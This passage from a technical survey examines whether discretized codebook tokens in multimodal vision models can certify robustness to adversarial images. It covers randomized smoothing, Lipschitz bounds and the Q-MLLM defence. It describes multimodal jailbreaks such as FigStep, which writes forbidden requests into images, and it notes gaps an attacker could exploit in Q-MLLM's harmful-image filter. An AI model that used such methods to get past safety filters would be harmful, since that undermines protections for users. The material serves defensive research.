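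The same calculation would work for the fixed grids of Mentzer and colleagues, which also round each number separately. It doesn't carry over to a learned codebook, where the nearest codeword depends on all the numbers in the vector.

Lechner and colleagues also warn that a network verified in ordinary arithmetic can become vulnerable after conversion to integers. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the code of GloRo, a well-known certification method, that let a model appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58 even though attacks within that budget succeeded. They also point out that a common way of calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

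### An encoder the size of CLIP

There seems to be no published deterministic bound for a whole encoder of CLIP's size, and the closest results cover only parts of one. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) bounds the sensitivity of individual attention layers in ViT-L, a vision transformer of about the same size. It shows that a layer becomes less sensitive when each patch puts nearly all its attention weight on one other patch. However, it measures sensitivity at particular ImageNet images, while a certificate needs a bound that holds across all the layers and at every image within the budget.

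*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) examines how CLIP rescales an image before its first layer. CLIP divides each colour channel by its standard deviation. The smallest is about 0.26, and dividing by it magnifies changes in that channel 3.8 times. If the Lipschitz constant of 10 in the first example applied to the rescaled image, the constant for the original pixels could be as high as 38, and the certified radius would fall from 0.04 to about 0.01.

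The obstacle with CLIP's image encoder is that it uses attention and was not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Size alone is not the obstacle, since the largest LipNeXt has several times as many parameters. A developer could instead train a new encoder with a small constant to imitate CLIP's. *LipSim* (2023) did this for DreamSim, a model that uses three vision transformers to judge how similar two images look, and its imitation has a constant of 1 by design. A codebook on top of such an encoder would have a computable radius for every token, but it is unknown whether the features would be good enough for a language model. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on images paired with text to future work.

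The available certificates for unmodified CLIP are probabilistic. Xia and colleagues obtained theirs by running the encoder on 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

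## What does randomized smoothing add to a codebook?

Randomized smoothing can certify a model without bounding its Lipschitz constant. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. The certificate therefore holds even if a quantizer makes the model's answer to a single image change abruptly. Whether quantization improves the certificate depends on where in the model the vote takes place.

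### How a vote becomes a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every colour value. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if *p* is above ½, the winner of the vote stays the same for every perturbation with

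‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value has a 90% chance of lying below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64.

The worst case is the most fragile model that still gives the winning answer on 90% of the noisy copies. This model divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise along δ is normally distributed, and the boundary lies 1.28σ from its centre. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the answer keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 1.28σ. Because a model could have this boundary, *p* alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

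A second version of the formula also uses the probability *q* of the runner-up:

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

It can certify an answer that wins with less than half the votes, which matters when there are thousands of possible answers.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends only on these probabilities, so the same formula covers a transformer, a quantizer or a whole multimodal model. The formula rests on a Lipschitz bound that holds for any model: Φ⁻¹(*p*) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of change in the image.

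The model has to answer well on noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't include, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with the same noise. The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet images, using the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
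| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

The largest LipNeXt from Hu and colleagues has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. A much smaller smoothed network from 2019 beats it on both, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike LipNeXt's.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely answer, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower limit on *p* that is correct with 99.9% probability. If the limit isn't above ½, the procedure abstains. Each image therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate.

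The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all *n* copies give the same answer, the lower limit on *p* is only α^(1/*n*), where α is the permitted chance of error. The table shows the resulting cap for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A multimodal model is far slower. Q-MLLM takes 1.18 seconds per query, so running 100,000 queries in sequence for one image and one prompt would take about 33 hours. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing requires so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer.

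Making a prediction with a smoothed classifier takes much less computation than certifying one. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make abstentions more frequent without leaving the certified radius, by finding a nearby image on which the vote is almost tied. This is possible because the certificate guarantees that the same class would get the most votes, but not that the vote would be clear enough to avoid abstaining. A deployed model therefore needs a safe response for when it abstains.

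Integer arithmetic helps a little by making smoothing faster. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) smooth networks that store their numbers as small integers. They draw the noise from a version of the bell curve that produces only whole steps, and their method runs four to five times faster than ordinary smoothing on computers and phones. Their certificate covers attacks that also change the input in whole steps.

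### Faint changes to every pixel

On a 224×224 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255. Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, that radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

A classifier that adds up all *d* colour values and compares the total with a threshold shows why. An attack that raises every value by ε raises the total by *d*ε. The random noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation there is only σ√*d*. The attack's effect relative to the noise therefore grows in proportion to √*d*.

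Other kinds of noise have the same problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the adding-up classifier to show that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across colour values, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise, including noise correlated between pixels. A certificate that works for every model requires the noise to look almost the same after the attacker's shift, since otherwise some model could tell the shifted noise from the original. The paper proves that the noise variance must then grow in proportion to *d* for at least 99% of the colour values.

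The amount of noise these results require depends on their constants. Suppose the certificate must cover perturbations of 8/255 on a 224×224 image whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than half the votes. Blum and colleagues' inequality then requires a typical noise level of at least 0.61 for any distribution. Kumar and colleagues' inequality requires at least 2.6 for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Gaussian noise with the standard formula needs about 18. Another distribution may need less than that, but even 0.61 is more than half the brightness range.

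Larger images don't necessarily have a smaller certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image with more pixels stays recognizable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. If doubling the width and height allows twice the noise, the ℓ2 radius and √*d* both double, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ radius, stays the same.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a cap on the ℓ2 radius that also contains 1/√*d*. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this cap does not shrink as *d* grows, because a typical noise vector has length σ√*d*. The two factors cancel and leave a cap of about 5σ. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reviews remedies that include reducing the dimension of the input and sampling from two noise distributions instead of one.

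These limits apply to certificates that treat the model as a black box. A proof that used the structure of a particular codebook could in principle do better.

### Voting on the final answer

The simplest way to combine smoothing with a codebook is to run the complete model on many noisy copies of the image and take a majority vote over its answers. If the answers are free text, the vote can be over labels, such as the "harmful" and "harmless" labels that Seferis and colleagues use. The formula is then the same with or without a quantizer, so the quantizer helps only if it makes the answers under noise more consistent, which raises *p*.

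Rounding to the nearest codeword probably would not keep the model's answer the same under noise by itself. On a 336×336 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 291, which is about 450 times the radius of 0.64 that it certifies when *p* = 0.9. Random noise moves features less than an attack of the same length would, but it will still push many of them out of their cells. The language model then has to give the same answer from different tokens. Training it on the tokens of noisy images would probably matter more than the margins.

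### Voting on each token

One can also vote on each patch's token separately. The encoder and quantizer process the noisy copies, and each patch gets its most common token. The language model then runs once, on the winning tokens. If every token has a certified radius of at least *r*, no perturbation with norm less than *r* can change the tokens or anything the language model computes from them.

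The confidence level has to hold for all the votes together. The usual method divides the permitted error probability equally among the tokens, so if the total is 0.001 and there are 576 tokens, each gets about 0.0000017. The same noisy copies can be used for every patch, since the method doesn't require the errors to be independent. With 100,000 copies, dividing the error reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

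A single weak token can sharply reduce the radius for the whole list. If 575 tokens each win 90% of their votes and one wins 55%, the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.06 at σ = 0.5. Codewords that lie close together make such weak tokens likely, because they split the votes. A token with 30% of the votes still has a radius of 0.19 if the runner-up has 10%, by the formula that uses both probabilities. But if two almost identical codewords get 45% each, the radius is zero, even if the language model treats them alike. Merging near-duplicate codewords before the vote would remove some of these ties.

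The radii also can't be combined to limit how many tokens an attacker changes, as margins can under a joint Lipschitz bound. The separate votes alone don't rule out a single perturbation that changes every token whose radius it exceeds. There seems to be no published test of such a vote on a learned image codebook, so the share of images whose 576 tokens are all stable is unknown.

### Averaging the features before rounding

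Xia and colleagues smooth the encoder itself. They scale each feature vector to length 1, average the vectors over noisy copies of the input, and prove that the direction of this average stays close to that of the clean feature. A developer could then round the average to a codeword.

Their theorem starts from the average cosine similarity *c* between the features of the noisy copies and the clean feature. They rescale it to a score between 0 and 1,

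*S* = (1 + *c*)/2,

and apply the Lipschitz property of Φ⁻¹ to *S* in place of a share of votes. For any perturbation of length ε, with ε/σ below Φ⁻¹(*S*), the cosine between the attacked image's averaged feature and the clean feature is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(*S*) − ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.5 gives the radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(*S*) − 0.674).

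Xia and colleagues estimated *S* from 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 ImageNet images. They left the encoders unchanged but trained a denoiser of about 10 million parameters to run before them and a small network to correct the features they output. The table shows the average certified ℓ2 radius for a cosine of 0.5, without and with these two networks.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, without | σ = 0.25, with | σ = 0.5, without | σ = 0.5, with |
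|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Most of the protection comes from the additions. Without them, doubling the noise lowers CLIP's certified radius, because the encoder performs poorly on noisy images. The best CLIP radius, 0.455, covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.3/255 on a 224×224 image.

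These figures are also slightly optimistic. The theorem assumes that *S* is known exactly, and the paper doesn't describe any correction for sampling error in the feature certificates, although it does use a confidence limit for ordinary smoothing. A radius of 0.455 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to *S* = 0.943. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, lowers *S* to 0.925 and the radius to 0.38. A sharper inequality would lower the radius less.

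### From a cosine to a codeword

A cosine of 0.5 allows the feature to rotate by 60 degrees, which is too much to guarantee that its token stays the same. If all codewords have length 1, the nearest codeword is the one with the highest cosine. If the clean feature also lies exactly on its codeword and another codeword is at right angles to it, the boundary between them is at 45 degrees, so the cosine has to stay above 0.707. This replaces 0.674 with 1.052 in the radius formula, which reduces the radius by about 0.38σ. At σ = 0.5, CLIP's average radius falls from 0.455 to 0.27.

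A limit of 60 degrees would be enough only if the codewords were at least 120 degrees apart, and no more than three directions can be that far apart in a space of any dimension. In a codebook of 16,000, many codewords will have neighbours less than 90 degrees away. If the cosine between two codewords is ρ, a feature that starts at one of them keeps its token as long as its cosine with that codeword stays above √((1 + ρ)/2). This condition is a special case of the formula Xia and colleagues derive for finding the best caption for an image.

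For codewords, a more direct calculation can give larger radii. The averaged feature is closer to codeword *a* than to *b* if its product with *a* − *b* is positive. One can rescale that product to a score between 0 and 1,

*S*_b = ½ + (average feature)·(*a* − *b*) / (2‖*a* − *b*‖),

and apply the same Lipschitz property. Codeword *a* then beats *b* within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(*S*_b), and the smallest radius over all *b* certifies the token. This tracks movement towards a particular boundary, whereas a limit on the angle has to assume that all the movement points there.

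The next table compares the two calculations at σ = 0.5. The clean feature lies on codeword *a*, and its average cosine with the noisy features is 0.887, which matches CLIP's average radius. We also assume that the noise has no preferred direction, so the average noisy feature still points along *a*.

| Cosine between *a* and *b* | Cosine needed to keep the token | Radius from the angle | Radius from the boundary |
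|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | none | 0.13 |

Both calculations are valid, so a developer can use whichever gives the larger radius. The angle calculation gives the larger radius when the features hardly move under noise. As *S* approaches 1, the radius from the angle grows without limit, while the boundary score can't exceed 0.854 for codewords at right angles.

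Voting on tokens may give a larger radius than either the angle or the boundary score. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies have features exactly on *a*, and the rest have features exactly on *b*, which is at right angles to *a*. The angle gives a radius of 0.30, the boundary score gives 0.39, and a vote gives 0.64. The vote's radius is larger because rounding each copy before combining the results counts a feature anywhere in the right cell as a full vote. Voting does worse when the noisy features scatter over many cells while their average stays in the right one.

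The certified radius depends as much on where the features lie relative to the candidates as on the noise. Xia and colleagues also certified two tasks in which the system picks the candidate vector closest to the image. With 50 ImageNet classes and candidate vectors trained to tell them apart, CLIP's average radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.82. When the candidates were captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, it was 0.035. Many captions describe similar scenes, so their vectors are close together. An ordinary codebook with thousands of entries probably resembles the captions more than the classes.

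The published certificates cover one vector that summarizes the whole image, but LLaVA-1.5 and similar models use hundreds of patch vectors. Joining these into one long vector would hide large changes to individual patches. With 576 patch vectors of equal length, one can turn by 45 degrees and the cosine similarity between the original and changed joined vectors only falls to 0.9995. Each patch therefore needs its own score, and the least stable patch again sets the radius.

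Xia and colleagues tested smoothed patch features in LLaVA-1.5, without a certificate. They averaged eight noisy copies, which took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 for a single copy. Under their strongest attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, smoothing raised accuracy at naming the object in a picture from 3.8% to 87.2%. At 32/255, accuracy fell to 35.2%. The 16/255 budget is more than 50 times what the average CLIP certificate covers. Eight copies are also too few for the theorem to describe the features the language model receives, because the theorem concerns the exact average.

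### Adding noise before rounding pixels

A certificate can also use what the developer knows about the quantizer. Zhang and Liang's randomized discretization, which adds noise to each pixel before rounding it, uses this knowledge in its bound on the divergence *D* between the processed clean and attacked images. Rounding can lower *D* but never raise it, because processing two random quantities in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. The reduction is large when a pixel lies close to one colour and far from the others, because the clean and attacked pixels then almost always round to the same colour.

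The bound has two parts. The first limits how much an attacker can influence the codebook, since its colours come from the image itself. The method keeps this part small by choosing the colours from 100 randomly sampled pixels with noise added. A codebook fixed after training would make this part zero. The second part adds up, over all pixels, the most that an attack could change the distribution of the rounded colour.

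Zhang and Liang prove the inequality, but they estimate the numbers they put into it. To find the worst change to a pixel, they assume that small changes act almost linearly and check only the eight corners of the permitted cube of colours. They also estimate averages over random codebooks by sampling, and don't describe any allowance for sampling error. Their certified accuracies therefore only approximate what the theorem would guarantee.

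The divergence also gives a looser guarantee than the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which can cancel the gain from rounding. For Gaussian noise without rounding, the divergence certifies an ℓ2 radius of σ times the lead of the winning answer. With *p* = 0.9 and two possible answers, that is 0.8σ, compared with 1.28σ from Cohen's formula. Rounding cuts the divergence bound to a third, which multiplies the radius by about 1.7. For a 299×299 image with a noise level of 32 steps, the rounded method then covers about 0.09 of a step if the right label gets 90% of the votes, and Cohen's formula without rounding covers 0.08. If the right label gets 99%, the rounded method covers 0.10 and Cohen's formula covers 0.14.

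Rounding did help against the attacks that Zhang and Liang tried. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images at the same noise level for attacks that change each colour value by up to 1, 2 or 4 steps.

| Defence | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding to five colours | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

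On clean images, noise and rounding lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%. With a smooth version of the rounding, replacing the colours chosen for each image with eight fixed, evenly spaced ones cut accuracy at 4 steps from 30.5% to 15.9%. A multimodal model's codebook is also fixed, but training makes it fit real images much better than those eight colours do.

The patch-based successors from Dong and Mao have a weaker claim to a certificate, because Dong and Mao estimated the divergence only for particular attacks. In those estimates, the original pixel method did better at small budgets, where a certificate based on divergence is most likely to hold, and the patch method did better only at larger budgets.

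### Rounding at a random threshold

Smoothing doesn't always need sampling. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) compute the vote exactly, using the fact that image files store only 256 levels for each colour value. Their certificates use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values.

The method is itself a form of rounding. For each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, it draws a random threshold between 0 and some width *w* of at least 1. The classifier receives only the threshold and which side of it the value lies on. If the threshold is above 1, the classifier receives a neutral grey and no information about the value.

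An attack on a value has an effect only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one. For a change of size *t*, the probability of this is *t*/*w*. Adding up over the image, the chance that the attack changes anything the classifier receives is at most ‖δ‖₁/*w*. The attack can therefore take at most that share of the votes from the winner and give the same share to a rival, so the winner is safe as long as

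‖δ‖₁ < *w*(*p* − *q*)/2.

An attacker can look for values right next to a fixed threshold, but if the threshold is random, no value is always close to it.

The sum of probabilities is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another, so Levine and Feizi derive every threshold from one random number. They add a fixed offset for each colour value and wrap around at *w*. A threshold can fall in any of the 255 gaps between 256 levels, so only 255 versions of the image exist when *w* = 1. Running the classifier on all of them gives *p* and *q* exactly, with no chance of a false certificate. The resulting ℓ1 certificates beat the previous best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

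The guarantee suits attacks that change a few values a lot. With *w* = 1, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, it covers a total change of 0.425, or 108 steps spread over the image in any way. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by 8/255 adds up to about 4,720. Even with a unanimous vote, covering that change would require *w* above 9,440, which would leave the classifier with information about only 16 of the 150,528 colour values.

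A random boundary could in principle protect learned features as well. Mentzer and colleagues use fixed grids with cells of width 1. If a developer shifted such a grid by a random amount in each coordinate, the chance that a boundary separated a clean feature from its attacked version would be at most the sum of the changes to its coordinates. A vote over random shifts would then need no margins, but it would still need a very small limit on how far an attack could move the encoder's features. With 576 patches of five numbers each, an average change of 0.0002 per number adds up to more than half, so the bound could not guarantee the result of even a unanimous vote.

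## Does an unchanged token mean an unchanged meaning?

Unchanged tokens do not reliably mean an unchanged meaning, because two images that people would describe differently can share all their tokens. An attack can also change nearly every token of an image without changing the model's answer.

### Token changes that don't matter

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs, using their attack that needs only the tokenizer's encoder, and counted the tokens that changed. They tested two classifiers that represent each picture with 128 tokens. The table separates attacks that caused a wrong classification from those that failed.

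| Classifier and ℓ∞ budget | Tokens changed, successful attacks | Tokens changed, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| Smaller, 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| Larger, 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| Larger, 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At 4/255 the two columns are almost equal, so the number of changed tokens hardly predicts whether the answer changes. An attack within that budget changed the tokens of these images, so no valid certificate could guarantee that their tokens stay fixed. For some of the images the label still stayed the same, although a stronger attack might have changed it.

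After adversarial fine-tuning, the same attack changed no tokens in most of the tests, but this is limited evidence of stability. Even after fine-tuning at 8/255, a stronger attack at 2/255 lowered the larger classifier's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.6% to 69.0%. The image affects this classifier only through its tokens, so the stronger attack must have changed some of them.

The meaning of a token list also depends on the network that uses it. UniTok has a decoder that rebuilds a picture from its tokens. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues forced a classifier to output a label of their choice, the picture rebuilt from the attacked tokens still looked like the original, and the classifier labelled the rebuilt picture correctly. The tokens had kept enough of the content for the decoder, but in a form that the classifier mishandled.

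Distances in feature space are also a poor measure of meaning. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, trained language models on several discretized versions of the same image features. One version used a single codebook. Another used a series of codebooks, each encoding what the previous ones left over, but kept only every second codebook and dropped the first, which holds the feature's coarse outline. This second version's average squared rounding error was 0.246, nine times the single codebook's 0.027, yet it averaged 60.7 on eight tests of image understanding, against the single codebook's 51.2. As in Apertus 1.5, the language model looks up its own vector for each index, so the rounding error never reaches it.

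### Different images, the same tokens

A 336×336 colour image takes about 2.7 million bits to store, but Q-MLLM's patch tokens hold about 8,000, so enormous numbers of images must share the same list of tokens. Most of those images are meaningless noise or differ in ways that nobody would notice. These collisions matter only when the images call for different answers.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their quantizer "may lead to spurious token collisions" between unrelated inputs, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their utility tests provide indirect evidence. On POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a photograph, Q-MLLM scores between 78.2 and 79.9 on the three parts, and LLaVA-1.5 scores between 82.3 and 84.1. Fine-tuning on a different dataset raised Q-MLLM's scores to between 82.4 and 85.9. Zhao and colleagues usually freeze the encoder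 and the codebooks during fine-tuning. If they did so here, the tokens didn't change and already contained the information needed for the higher scores, so collisions weren't the main cause of the lower ones.

Visibly different images can also have very similar vectors before any rounding takes place. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of such images whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95. To confirm that the images differed, it required a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The resulting test has 150 pairs with simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got both questions right on fewer than a quarter of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

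In a related test, a CLIP model had to match two images to their captions. The 336-pixel version, which LLaVA-1.5 and Q-MLLM use, failed on all 15 pairs that differed in orientation and on 14 of the 15 that differed in text. These results concern the single vector that summarizes an image, and the patch vectors may preserve more. But a quantizer can't restore a difference the encoder has nearly erased, and two vectors close together are likely to round to the same codeword, especially if the codebook is small.

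Text in images is particularly fragile. Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *VTBench* that slight distortions can make characters unreadable or change a sentence's meaning, and they found that discrete tokenizers often lose text when they rebuild an image. If scans reading "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" round to the same tokens, the model's answer will be wrong for one of them.

How much information a tokenizer loses depends on its training as well as its number of codewords. *InsightTok* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained to preserve text and faces. At the same compression ratio, reading accuracy for text in its rebuilt images was 28.89 percentage points higher than for the next-best tokenizer.

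### A valid proof and a wrong answer

An attacker can exploit a model's failure to respond to real differences. The usual adversarial example changes the model's answer and leaves the meaning of the image alone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's label for an image *x* that it classifies correctly, and *O*(*x*) the label that people give. The attacker looks for an image *x*′ with

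*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*) and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where people still recognize *x*′ as something and don't just see a smudge.

They made such examples from MNIST digits both automatically and by hand. The automated method took a digit, searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. For the handmade set, one of the researchers altered 50 digits in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

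| ℓ∞ budget | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran these digits through a published classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the certificate implied, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct but relied on the false premise that a change of up to 0.4 leaves the digit the same.

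Rounding can produce this failure. If a quantizer turns every pixel below 0.5 black, a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4 on a black background disappears, although a person can read it easily. Binary-ABS, one of the classifiers in the study, rounds pixels this way. On the automatically generated examples that changed the label people gave, it agreed with the new label 0% of the time at a budget of 0.3 and 8% at 0.4. An undefended network agreed 33% and 51% of the time.

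Adversarial training can also cause this problem without rounding. A network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and no quantizer agreed with people on 0% and 16% of these examples. Training with larger budgets made networks worse on them, and Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones.

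Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that matches human judgement, which might avoid the problem, is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose that every image of a digit were closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of a different digit. A developer could then store one example of each digit and correctly label any new image by its nearest example. The perfect distance would therefore provide a perfect classifier. The same applies to a codebook whose cells never mix meanings.

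The edits that change what people see in a photograph are larger than those today's certificates cover. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an edit with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to 224×224 photographs and showed each result to people for a fifth of a second. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

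Most ImageNet certificates cover ℓ2 radii of 3 or less, so few of them are likely to include a change of subject, though they may already include changes to small details such as a decimal point. Larger certified radii would increase the risk. An ℓ2 radius of 12.2, enough to cover every change of 8/255 to a 224×224 image, isn't far below the size of the pineapple edit.

### Images with no harmless original

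Two of the attacks on Q-MLLM involve no perturbation. FigStep writes the forbidden request into a picture, and MM-SafetyBench illustrates the request with an image generator. The resulting images can be much farther from an innocent image than any certificate covers. For example, if black lettering covers 5% of a white 336×336 page, the page's ℓ2 distance from a blank one is about 130. A certificate around the page with the request on it would only guarantee that small changes to the page don't change the model's response, whether that is a refusal or compliance.

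Q-MLLM avoided a harmful response on 96.6% of FigStep requests and 96.5% of MM-SafetyBench requests, compared with 43.0% and 64.8% for LLaVA-1.5. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the same requests as typed text without pictures, it refused all of them, so the remaining failures came from adding the pictures.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to rounding, which they say degrades the harmful content in the image. That may be part of the explanation, but Q-MLLM can still read text in images. It scores 19.4 on the text-reading part of MM-Vet, a general test of multimodal models, against 21.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Q-MLLM also uses Llama 2 as its language model, while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, so some of the difference in safety may come from Llama 2's own safety training. The filter for harmful pictures may also have caught some of the images. Zhao and colleagues don't separate these effects.

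A defence that works because the model reads badly would also weaken as tokenizers improve. Zou and colleagues used 16 codebooks and far more training data to build a discretized model that scores 95.4 on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents. Qwen3-VL, a continuous model of similar size, scores 96.1. A model that reads scanned documents this well can presumably read a forbidden request too, so it has to recognize that it should refuse.

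### A filter with 128 verdicts

Q-MLLM's filter for harmful images uses discretization differently, and some of its behavior can be proved. It rounds the vector summarizing the whole image to one of 128 codewords. Each codeword has a fixed label, either neutral or one of seven harmful categories: pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives. If the label isn't neutral, Q-MLLM refuses without running its language model.

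Zhao and colleagues set the verdicts with 50 example images from each harmful category and 500 neutral ones. They found the codeword for each image. If a single harmful category made up more than 60% of the images at a codeword, that category became the codeword's verdict. Otherwise the codeword counted as neutral. The threshold made little difference because most harmful categories fall mainly on one or two codewords of their own. Raising it from 40% to 80% lowered the average refusal rate for harmful images from 76.7% to 75.7% across five randomly drawn sets of examples.

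In the main test, the filter refused 75.9% of harmful images, averaged over the seven categories. The rate was highest for pornography, at 92.3%, and lowest for insulting gestures, at 62.9%. The filter also refused 3.6% of neutral images. SafeCLIP, the best of the other defences, refused 66.8% of harmful images and 3.2% of neutral ones. LLaVA-1.5 on its own refused about 1% of the harmful images.

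With so few codewords, a developer can read the entire table of verdicts and find mistakes in the rule that sets them. Suppose half the example images at some codeword show guns and the other half show knives. Neither category exceeds 60%, so the rule marks the codeword as neutral, even though every image there is harmful. Some codewords may also have received very few examples or none, since 850 images spread over 128 codewords averages fewer than seven each. A person could correct all such entries in an afternoon.

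If a codeword's entry is marked "refuse", the filter refuses every image that maps to that codeword, including unseen images and images altered by new attacks. This guarantee requires no margin or sampling because the filter only looks up the answer. The aircraft networks were similar in this respect, since Jia and Rinard checked every rounded input. But those inputs were physical measurements, so each rounded input covered a known range of distances, directions and speeds. In Q-MLLM, a neural network assigns images to codewords, and there is no proof that it assigns every picture of a gun to a codeword marked "gun". It assigned about a quarter of the harmful test images to neutral codewords.

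A certificate around a particular photograph would be easier to obtain here than for the patch tokens, because it involves one vector instead of 576, and that vector has only 127 other codewords it could move to. Even a move would be acceptable if the new codeword were also classified as harmful. With a bound on the encoder or a smoothed vote, a developer could prove that a filter that catches a particular picture of a gun would still catch it after any small perturbation. For a picture the filter misses, the same calculation would prove only that it also misses nearby copies. Zhao and colleagues computed no such certificate, and they tested the filter on unaltered harmful pictures, not on ones an attacker had adjusted to reach a neutral codeword.

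The filter also does not use the typed request. It gives a photograph of a kitchen knife the same verdict whether the user asks how to sharpen the knife or how to hurt someone with it, so no assignment of verdicts to codewords can be right for both requests.

### What a kilobyte of tokens can hold

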